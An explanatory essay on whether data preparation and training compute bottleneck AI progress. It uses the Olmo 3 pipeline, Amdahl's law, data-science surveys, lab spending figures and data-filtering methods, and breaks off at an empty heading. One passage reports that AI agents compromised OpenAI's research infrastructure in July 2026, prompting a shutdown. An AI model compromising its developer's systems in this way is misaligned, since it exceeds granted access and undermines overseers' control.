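# Data preparation and training compute as bottlenecks on AI progress, and whether self-improving AI would remove them

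## What goes into an AI model, and when is one input a bottleneck?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. It can then answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Building one takes data, people to design and supervise the work, and compute, meaning calculations on specialised chips. Raw data need a lot of preparation and the chips are expensive, so people often name data preparation and training compute as the two bottlenecks on AI progress. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the pace of the whole, so that speeding up everything else helps little. Some researchers expect AI systems to remove both bottlenecks by doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whether that is plausible depends on what kind of limit each bottleneck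 is, which is easier to judge after seeing how a model is built.

### How developers build a model

Outsiders know little about how the leading AI companies work, which is the starting point of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, is more open. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models, from raw data to finished product, and reports how long the training took. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The best commercial models need far more computing, but the steps come in much the same order.

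Building a model starts with data. The Olmo team gathered web pages, computer code and academic papers, converted the papers from PDF to plain text, and removed duplicates across the whole collection. This left about 9 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), from which the team drew a training mix of roughly 6 trillion. People choose the sources, write the software and decide how much of each kind of text the model will see, while computers do the bulk processing. To find out whether a different mix would yield a better model, someone has to train a model on it and measure the results.

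Developers therefore train small models on different versions of the data and compare their scores. Olmo's small-scale tests went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the largest of these tests needed only about 1/1,800 as many as the final pretraining run. But models this small often do no better than chance on mathematics and coding questions, and the differences between their scores can be too small to distinguish from random variation.

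Ettinger and colleagues therefore worked on improving the measurements. They used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to help group benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), looked for smoother measures that show progress before a small model can answer anything correctly, and dropped the noisiest tests. An algorithm proposed the groups, then people chose the cut-off and moved a few tests by hand. The pace at this stage depends on how quickly people can come up with an idea, get a finished run, read the result and decide what to try next.

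Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning, in which the model's parameters are adjusted to predict the next token in the general data. People make most of the decisions before it starts. During the run, engineers monitor it and restart it when it crashes, and the chips determine how fast it goes. Olmo then went through two short extra stages, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more select material and training on long documents to teach it to handle longer inputs.

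Post-training then teaches particular skills and behaviour. Olmo's reasoning model first imitated worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, it attempted tasks and received a reward for good answers (reinforcement learning). Post-training relies more on human judgment than pretraining does, because there is less theory to guide it. The Olmo team could not calculate the best settings, so it ran each stage several times and compared the results.

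| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | What ran | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 512 chips at first, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Midtraining | Two parallel runs on 512 chips each | About 1.5 days |
| Long documents | One run on 1,024 chips | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Four parallel runs on 256 chips each | About 2 days, including tests |
| Preference tuning | Parallel runs on 64 chips each | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days by unstable machines |
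| Reinforcement learning | The final runs | About 5 days, at least one of them lost to faults |

The whole process took about 56 days, with testing throughout. Testing takes a larger share of the compute in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. The 56 days are counted from the start of the training run, so they exclude the earlier data work and the experiments on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer that the team used to work out the recipe. Any substantial new research idea would have lengthened the schedule further.

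A list of stages also makes the work look tidier than it is. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in every stage.

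AI systems now do part of the research work that people used to do. According to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body (November 2026), AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents do some tasks much better than others. In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's series of reports on its own research, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model.

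### Three uses of compute, and algorithmic efficiency

Compute has three uses. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into trial runs and tests that do not produce the released model, such as training Olmo's miniature models. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, whether for a customer or as an agent doing research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* similarly divides its estimates for five of the largest developers into research, training and inference.

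The uses of compute overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers before anything can score them, so much of that training consists of running the model. The uses also compete for chips. A company that gives more chips to AI agents doing research has fewer left for those agents' experiments.

A model's ability depends on the training method as well as the amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI explains it with a graph of ability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the line to the left because the same ability takes less compute. If a new method reaches the old score with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3. Multiplying the gain by the compute used gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same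 result.

The term "algorithmic efficiency" is somewhat misleading, because it covers better data as well as better algorithms, and better data may account for most of the gain. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called software progress. For example, the small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of 2020, but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

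Some improvements also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> calculations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many calculations. Small tests can therefore underestimate an improvement, but they can also overestimate one. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small models and fail in large ones.

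Developing algorithms that save training compute thus takes compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

### Effort, cost and pace

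A step in this process can take up most of people's time, use most of the money, or delay everything else. These are easily confused, but any of them can be true without the others.

Suppose six of a team's ten people spend three weeks labelling data for the next model while the chips are busy with a six-week training run. Labelling takes most of the team's working hours in those weeks, but making it instant would not start the next run any sooner, because the chips would still be busy. The team would only save wages or free six people for other work. If the chips were instead idle until the labels arrived, labelling would be the bottleneck.

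Cost is also a poor guide to which input is the bottleneck. Stages of training differ in how much ability a given amount of compute adds, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out, so the most expensive stage may not matter most for the next improvement. An example of pace changing for other reasons than compute comes from late 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Training compute may still have been important, since the company might have gone slower with less of it.

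The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps needed before an improvement reaches a model: designing it, writing the tests, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merging the successful idea into a main training run. A failure at any step, however small the step, can hold up the rest.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down its container service, which gives models in training an isolated place to run code, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The service is presumably a small part of the budget, but compute use in reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A deliberate two-week pause on the newest models explains part of the drop.

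Events in August suggest the opposite. OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable class of model, and the following week the chips allocated to Astra for this kind of work fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. The restriction was a bottleneck for work on Astra but hardly one for the total amount of computing. So an input can only be called a bottleneck for a particular result, and the way to test this is to change that input alone and see whether the result arrives sooner or later.

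### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering puts numbers on this. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a program helps only as far as the program spends its time in that part. If a step takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes instant, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

Surveys of data scientists have put the share of time spent on data work at around 80% in some cases and 45% in others. If *s* is 80%, eliminating data work would cut a 100-day project to 20 days, making it 5 times as fast. If *s* is 45%, the project would take 55 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. For a step that takes 20% of the time, even a tool that eliminated the step would only cut the project to 80 days, making it 1.25 times as fast.

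Steps rarely become instant. If a step becomes *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). Making the 80% step ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of about 3.6, and the unimproved steps then take up most of the remaining time.

These then become the new limit. Suppose the 20 days left in the first example consist of a 15-day training run and 5 days of review. The run took 15% of the old schedule and takes 75% of the new one. Halving it saves 7.5 days in either case, which is 7.5% of the old schedule but more than a third of the new one. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks as automation proceeds. It also expects that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

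The law assumes that the steps follow one another, and *s* is a share of elapsed time, not of working hours or money. A survey of how people spend their week therefore doesn't supply *s*, as the labelling example shows. The breakdown of Olmo's 56 days does, at least for the training phase. Making the 9 days of post-training instant would make that phase about 1.2 times as fast, whereas making the 47 days of pretraining and its two follow-up stages instant would make it about six times as fast.

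Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems. AI developers may well do the same, running more experiments per model when experiments become easier. In that case, the next model would arrive no earlier but may be better.

### Human-paced and machine-paced progress

Progress is human-paced when the time between improvements depends mainly on how fast people think, write, check and agree, so extra chips would shorten that time very little. It is machine-paced when the time depends mainly on how long the calculations take, so extra staff would make little difference. Most real work mixes the two, in proportions that differ from step to step. Working out Olmo's recipe involved many rounds of human judgement, while the pretraining run involved few and took 44.5 days on the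 chips available.

Machine-paced work can still be slow. Olmo's supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours of machine-paced training, and then the team spent about 12 hours testing and combining versions of the model and choosing one. An AI system that did the second part instantly would cut the round from about 48 hours to 36. To get below that, the team would need more or faster chips, or a training method that needs fewer calculations.

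## How much of the work of building AI is data preparation?

There is only thin evidence for the claim, often repeated, that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data, and the people it describes mostly do a different kind of work from building the largest AI models. Data preparation means collecting, cleaning, filtering, labelling and mixing the material that a model learns from, where cleaning means removing or repairing bad material. If the companies that build the largest models also spent 80% of their time this way, automating data preparation could speed them up a great deal.

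### Where the 80% figure comes from

The 80% figure was in circulation by August 2014, when the New York Times published *For Big-Data Scientists, 'Janitor Work' Is Key Hurdle to Insights*. The article said that data scientists spend 50% to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data, "according to interviews and expert estimates". So 80% was the top of a range of informed guesses. Later writers tended to drop the qualifications. Christine Chai, in CHANCE's *The Importance of Data Cleaning*, repeated the range as time spent on "cleaning and organizing", omitting data collection and the source of the estimate.

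Two years later a survey seemed to confirm the number. CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning and labelling services, published the results in its *2016 Data Scientist report*. A chart in the report gave 60% to cleaning and organising data, 19% to collecting it, 9% to mining it for patterns, 4% to refining algorithms, 3% to building training sets, and 5% to other work. The first two figures add up to 79%, and Gil Press reported in Forbes that data preparation "accounts for about 80% of the work of data scientists". CrowdFlower's report leaves out the number of respondents, but Press gave it as about 80 in a passage that Angela Guess quotes in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*.

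The percentages almost certainly count people, not hours. A textbook chapter, *The central role of data quality*, points out that the chart could mean either, but CrowdFlower's wording strongly supports the first reading. The chart's heading is "What data scientists spend the most time doing", and the text below it describes the 60% as three out of every five people surveyed. In a shorter summary, CrowdFlower (2016) again wrote that 60% "said they spent the most time" on cleaning and organising. A second chart, on the least enjoyable part of the job, has the same six categories and also adds up to 100%, and its percentages can only be shares of people.

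The share of people who name cleaning as their biggest task can be very different from the share of time spent on it. If everyone spent 30% of the week on cleaning and 14% on each of the other five activities, they would all name cleaning, and the chart would show 100% for something that takes less than a third of their time. More generally, a person who picks cleaning from six activities must spend at least a sixth of their time on it and might spend all of it, while a person who picks something else could still spend almost half their time cleaning. If 60% of people pick cleaning, the average share of time could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 80%. With only 80 respondents, the 60% itself would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, even if CrowdFlower had picked them at random.

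The figure spread anyway. Leigh Dodds, a data specialist, traced its citations from an IBM marketing page to a Harvard Business Review post, then to an IBM blog, and finally to CrowdFlower's survey. CrowdFlower's report had also mentioned the New York Times estimate, so a reader could easily have mistaken two weak sources for several independent ones. Both IBM and CrowdFlower had products to sell to people who thought they were spending too long on their data.

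### Surveys that asked about time

Other surveys asked people what share of their time they spend on data, which is closer to what the 80% claim is about. Anaconda, which sells software for data scientists, found an average of about 45% in 2020. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* reports that cleaning took a little over a quarter of the average day and loading, which means moving data into the system that will analyse them, took 19%. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* put preparation and cleaning at 37.75%. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives no average in *Data Science*, but nearly half of its respondents spent 30% or more of their time on data preparation. Dodds collected the results of several other surveys.

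| Survey | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, 2015 | People who named it as one of their most time-consuming tasks | 66.7% for cleaning and organising |
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | People who named it as their most time-consuming task | 60% for cleaning and organising, 19% for collecting |
| CrowdFlower, 2017 | People who named it as their most time-consuming task | 51% for collecting, labelling, cleaning and organising together |
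| Kaggle, 2018 | Share of time in a typical project | About 11% for gathering, 15% for cleaning |
| Figure Eight (CrowdFlower's later name), 2019 | People who spend at least a quarter of their time on managing, cleaning or labelling data | 73.5% of technical respondents |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Share of time | About 45%, including loading |
| Anaconda, 2022 | Share of time | 37.75% |
| JetBrains, 2023 | People who spend at least 30% of their time on data preparation | Nearly 50% |

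CrowdFlower's result fell from 79% to 51% in a year, even though the 2017 category also included labelling. The 2017 sample was larger, at 179 people according to TDWI's *How do data scientists really feel about their work* (2017). A drop that large probably comes more from the survey's wording and choice of respondents than from any change in the job.

Survey averages for the share of time spent on data preparation range from about 26%, in a survey by Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, to 45%, in one by Anaconda. Anaconda describes its method more fully than most. Its 2022 survey ran online from 25 April to 14 May, and 1,966 people answered the question about time. But they were not a random sample of the profession. For its *2021 State of Data Science Report* (2021), the company recruited respondents through social media, its email list and its website, and offered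 a prize draw to those who finished. Respondents also have to rely on memory, because few people record how they divide their weeks.

A newer survey points to a similar or lower share. *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025) covers 1,400 analysts. Those in the UK spent the most time collecting and preparing data, at 11.29 hours a week, or about 28% of a 40-hour week.

If the lower figures are right, Amdahl's law implies that automating data preparation could speed up a project much less. Dodds also disagrees that these hours are wasted, because analysts learn what their data contain by working with them. An analyst who received perfectly clean data would still need some of that time to understand them.

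### Why the surveys tell us little about AI laboratories

These surveys cover data scientists and analysts in ordinary organisations. About two-thirds of CrowdFlower's respondents in 2016 had worked in the field for five years or less, and the company's examples of data cleaning included checking lists, removing commas and debugging databases. Anaconda's respondents in 2022 spent 16% of their time on reports and presentations and 13% on charts. A typical job might be to combine a bank's customer records from several systems, fit a fairly small statistical model and explain the result to managers. One person may do all of this, so the share of their time spent on each part is a meaningful measure.

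A laboratory that trains large language models divides the work differently. Some people may work on data full-time while others work on chips or testing and never touch the data. There is far too much text to clean by hand, so software does most of the processing, as it did for Olmo. Adding another trillion tokens may take the staff little extra time, whereas a bank analyst with twice as many messy databases has roughly twice as much to sort out.

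Laboratories also pay other companies for a lot of human work on data. Even a well-designed survey of laboratory employees would not count those hours, so spending gives a better idea of how much work there is.

### What laboratories spend on data

The outside companies hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to judge models' answers and produce training material. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, says good statistics on what laboratories pay for this don't exist. Investors and industry insiders gave rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue puts spending across all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' internal work. That estimate is from 2026, when spending should have been higher, so at least one of the two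 is probably fairly inaccurate.

The vendors' revenues suggest that billions is the right order of magnitude. Mercor, one of the largest, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), which cites a financial document reported by The Information. In August, Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported annual revenue rates of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. These rates multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, which is why Mercor's is more than twice its half-year revenue. Some of the vendors' income comes from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

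Compute costs much more than outside data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares billions of dollars a year for outside data with tens of billions for compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is more than DePue estimates all laboratories together pay data vendors in a year. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

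Daniel Kang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that high-quality human data for post-training costs more than the marginal compute, meaning the extra computing needed for that training. This is compatible with the company accounts, though they seem to show the opposite. Human data can cost more than the computing for post-training and still be a modest part of a company's budget, because the compute bill also covers pretraining, experiments and serving customers.

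Payments to vendors don't include the cost of data that laboratories make themselves. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems, and the laboratory can train the next model on those whose answers are correct. Transformer mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute, but doesn't say who made them. For Anthropic, 20% of all compute in the first half of 2026 would be about $1.8 billion, or about $1.2 billion if the guesses refer only to compute for training, research and internal use.

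This guess would be hard to replace with a measurement, because the boundary between generating data and training is unclear. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, the same computation could reasonably count as either. Generating data is also only one part of preparing it, so the 20% may leave out other work, such as the small training runs used to find the best mix of sources.

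There is even less evidence about how much staff time goes into data preparation. Technical reports on new models often list contributors, and researchers have used these lists to estimate labour costs. One method, described in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025), combines the number of named contributors with public salary data. But the lists don't show how many hours each person spent on data. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that figure covers the whole company.

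The contractors' working time may well be comparable. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. If they earned an average of $100 an hour, though the real figure may be quite different, this would pay for 4.1 million hours, about what 4,000 full-time employees work in six months. Several laboratories share those hours, but most of these laboratories also buy from Mercor's competitors.

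### What the text would cost if its writers were paid

Kandpal and Raffel focus mainly on a much larger group of workers, the people who wrote the text that models learn from. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the cost of training each one with the estimated cost of paying people to write its training data from scratch.

Their assumptions deliberately keep the cost low. Each writer produces 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time to think. Writers earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. The 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

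By the same method, typing out Olmo's training mix of 6 trillion tokens would cost roughly $9.6 billion. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the mix comes to 4.5 trillion words, which would take 2.5 billion hours to type, or a year of full-time work for 1.25 million people.

For every model in the study, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for most the ratio was between 10 and 1,000. It was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also looked at ten organisations that had recently trained models on large collections of text. Paying the writers would have cost eight of them more than 10% of a year's revenue, and three of them more than a full year's revenue.

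Laboratories pay far less than this estimate. They download most of their text from the internet for free, and Kandpal and Raffel know of no payments to the people who wrote it. Some publishers and social media companies have sold licences, but these cover a small part of the text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* is an argument about what laboratories owe. If laboratories had to pay by the word, they would probably buy far less text and choose it more carefully, so the estimate also isn't a good forecast of what they would spend.

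The estimate also has little bearing on the pace of AI development today. The work that went into existing web pages is already done, so it doesn't delay the next model. But a laboratory that needs new material, such as a lawyer's step-by-step solution to an unusual case, has to pay for it at current wages and wait for someone to write it.

### The share at the leading laboratories

Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The remaining 42% covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and any data the company bought, so bought data accounted for less than 42% of the total, and probably far less. Anthropic's own data work would add to that. If the guess that 20% of compute went to generating data is roughly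 right, that compute cost another $1.5 billion, or about 12% of operating expenses.

Data preparation's share of human working time is much less certain and depends on whose time is counted. If contractors are included, data work could plausibly make up a large part of the hours that go into a new model. For employees alone, the published figures don't support even a rough estimate. Either way, the surveys of ordinary data scientists are no reason to put the share at 80%.

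The share may also be rising. DePue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because free text on the internet is running out and much of what models still lack exists only inside companies or in people's heads. Spending would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026 to reach that level. DePue also argues that a lack of data, not of computing power or better algorithms, now limits how fast AI can take over work across the economy.

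Spending figures can't confirm that claim, because it is about pace. To test it, outsiders would need to know how long a laboratory's chips sit idle for lack of data, and how long finished data goes unused because no chips are free.

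## How is training data cleaned, and how much does it improve a model?

Cleaning web text for a language model mostly means discarding it. Only about 1% of the web documents that the Olmo team started with ended up in the training mix. In small experiments, better data has cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of about 12 since 2019, although the reduction is probably smaller for larger models.

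### From web pages to usable text

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made between 2013 and 2024. A program extracted the readable text from the web code, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Fixed rules then removed whatever was unlikely to be useful prose, such as pages from blocked addresses, very short or very long documents, and text with too few letters. Another rule deleted stock phrases like "items in cart" and dropped any document that had little else in it. A small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) estimated how likely each document was to be English, and the team kept those that scored at least 0.65.

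The table follows the documents through the whole process, using figures from Ettinger and colleagues.

| After this step | Share of the original documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% |
| Blocked web addresses | 99% |
| Length limits | 59% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 37% |
| Repetition within a document | 24% |
| Stock phrases and lines full of numbers | 21% |
| Language detection | 19% |
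| Suspicious sentences | 15% |
| Exact duplicates | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | 3.8% |
| Quality selection and mixing | 1.2% at most |

The last figure is an upper limit because the count for the final mix seems to include some documents more than once.

How much each step removes depends on the order of the steps, because a document that breaks several rules is counted only under the first. Language detection removed 2.4% of Olmo's documents, presumably because earlier steps had already removed most non-English pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied an English filter on its own to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the text was left. Language detection is also slow, so it makes sense to run it late, on fewer documents.

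Running the rules, language detection and quality scoring described below took about 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost roughly $11,300, less than 1% of the price of renting the chips for training.

Choosing the rules takes more thought, because a rule that works for most pages can fail badly on some. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that the usual rules delete many pages of mathematics and science, because formulas contain few ordinary letters. The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, used a model and manual checks to measure how often each rule was right, then dropped five rules and loosened three. The new rules kept 87.3% of the documents, whereas the old ones would have kept 32.6%.

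People also had to decide what counts as private. Olmo's PDF collection contained names and employers, which are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. Human annotators identified the kinds of document people normally publish, and models then applied these categories to 156 million files and removed 4.9% of the files.

### Finding duplicates

Three-quarters of the documents that passed Olmo's rules were copies or near-copies of others. Exact copies are easy to find because the software turns each text into a short number called a hash, and identical texts get identical hashes. Removing exact copies cut the remaining documents by 67%.

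Near-copies are harder to find, because changing one word gives a completely different hash. A common way to measure the similarity of two documents is to count the distinct short word sequences they share and divide by the total number of distinct sequences in the two. For example, "the museum opens at nine every day" and "the museum opens at ten every day" each contain six pairs of neighbouring words. They share four pairs and have eight distinct pairs in total, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

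The Olmo team had 12.7 billion documents at this point, which would require about 80 billion billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids nearly all of them. It gives every word pair a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. If the smallest of the eight numbers belongs to "every day", both museum sentences contain it and their numbers match. If it belongs to "at ten", only the second sentence contains it and the numbers differ. Each of the eight word pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, so the chance of a match is 4/8, the same as the similarity. Repeating this with many numberings gives a good estimate of the similarity without comparing the texts.

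The Olmo team used sequences of five tokens and 286 numberings, in 26 groups of 11. The software flagged two documents if all 11 numbers in any group matched. For documents with similarity *J*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *J*<sup>11</sup>)<sup>26</sup>.

That is about 1% for a similarity of 0.5 and 90% for a similarity of 0.8. The software could look up matching groups like words in an index. It then checked the flagged documents more carefully and kept the most recent version of each.

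Finally, the team searched for passages of at least 500 bytes that appeared more than once, such as page headers. Removing them cut the text by 14% but eliminated hardly any whole documents.

MinHash still misses pages that share a template but few exact phrases. Li and colleagues found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, including salary calculators for different states. They searched by comparing meaning instead of wording, which produces more false alarms. Even among the most similar pairs, their improved method had a false positive rate of 28%.

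### Scoring quality

Developers train a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text to separate clear explanations from dull advertisements, which rules and duplicate searches can't do. The Olmo team used questions with explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as good examples, and a sample of web pages as ordinary ones. The classifier then scored every document.

Developers disagree about how strictly to filter training data. DataComp-LM, an influential 2024 project, kept only the top 10% of its filtered and deduplicated web pages, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The quality classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes only about 3% of the English text. The Olmo team discarded the bottom 40% of documents in each of 24 topics and repeated the best ones up to seven times. It could choose which documents the model would see more than once because it had already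 removed accidental copies.

FineWeb-Edu, another collection from 2024, gets its examples from a large language model instead. Its developers prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 450,000 web pages, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings and ran it on the rest of the collection. Running the large model on billions of pages would take far too much compute, but the small one can approximate its ratings with much less. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team repeated the procedure with the same pages and prompt but a different model, to avoid the restrictions on Llama's use.

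Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a 300-million-parameter model on the labels. GPT-4o read about one document for every 78,000 that the smaller model had to score. The smaller model gives each document nine scores, including writing, logic and practical helpfulness, because Li and colleagues think a single score makes the collection too uniform. People still have to decide which qualities to ask for. If the prompt rewards textbook-like prose, the filter will score it higher, even when a forum post contains rarer information.

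### Removing test questions and choosing the mixture

A model that has already seen a benchmark's questions may score well from memory. For the later stages of base training, the Olmo team searched the data for sequences of words that also appeared in its benchmarks. If the surrounding text matched closely enough, the software deleted the document. Staff read many examples to set the threshold for a match, and fixed an early version that missed one benchmark because of a processing error. Some existing datasets contained complete sets of test questions. Removing these questions lowered scores on several benchmarks but raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

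The remaining choice is how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team trained many tiny 30-million-parameter models on different random mixtures. It aimed for about five models per category, so 24 web topics would need around 120. It fitted equations to the results to predict how well any mixture will do, then searched for the best mixture that wouldn't repeat any category too often. That mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on it did worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

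For the later, more selective stage of training, the team collected or generated candidate datasets and tested them in short runs. A typical run used 5 billion tokens from the candidate and 5 billion of ordinary web text. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources, carried out 80 of these runs and chose five sources.

Such trials can measure a trade-off, but someone has to decide which result to prefer. In one comparison, a model trained on a mixture heavy in mathematics and code scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. A model trained on a mixture heavy in general questions and answers scored 27.5 and 78.1, respectively. The team chose a compromise mixture that produced scores of 57.3 and 77.4.

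### Changing only the data

Researchers measure how much cleaning helps by training the same model on the same number of tokens from different collections. DataComp-LM turned this into a public contest where participants could change the data but not the training recipe. DataComp-LM's collection and FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered, have since become standard points of comparison.

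*FLUX* (2026) compared FineWeb and DataComp-LM with a newer collection, also called FLUX, by training models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. The average score on nine benchmarks was 48.83 for FineWeb, 50.48 for DataComp-LM and 51.92 for FLUX. FLUX's cleaning method also kept more text, getting 50 billion tokens from a single Common Crawl snapshot, compared with 40 billion for DataComp-LM's method. Li and colleagues trained models of the same size on about a trillion tokens and report an average gain of 1.8% over earlier collections, including FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM and the data behind Olmo.

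Both teams tested their own collections, so they may have picked benchmarks that suit them. Models this small also score close to chance on hard questions. The FLUX model got 32.14% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. The benefit of filtering over not filtering is easier to establish. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

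How developers use the quality scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. The Olmo team compared two approaches by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The first kept only the highest-scoring web documents and repeated them all equally. The second kept a wider range and repeated the best documents most. Models trained the second way predicted correct answers better in every category. For code, their error was 0.719 bits per byte, compared with 0.880 for the best of the four cut-offs tested under the first approach.

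These results all come from models trained with little compute. A developer with only enough compute to train on a small part of the web should choose the best part, but with more compute, the discarded pages may still improve a model. Mohri and colleagues tested this with a sample of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, making many passes through the data. The raw text did worst when compute was limited, but with a large enough model and enough training, it did better than all five filtered versions.

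Junk text also did surprisingly little harm to larger models. Adding documents whose words were in random order hurt the smallest model but eventually helped larger ones. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn good and bad text separately, while in a small model the two compete for it. They still expect false statements that look like reliable text to do harm, though they found few of these in Common Crawl.

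They estimate that training on raw text would start to work better than training on one standard filtered version of the full archive at about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. The estimate extrapolates a long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion. If it is roughly right, filtering is still worthwhile today, but the strictest filters will become counterproductive as training compute grows.

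### Making data for post-training

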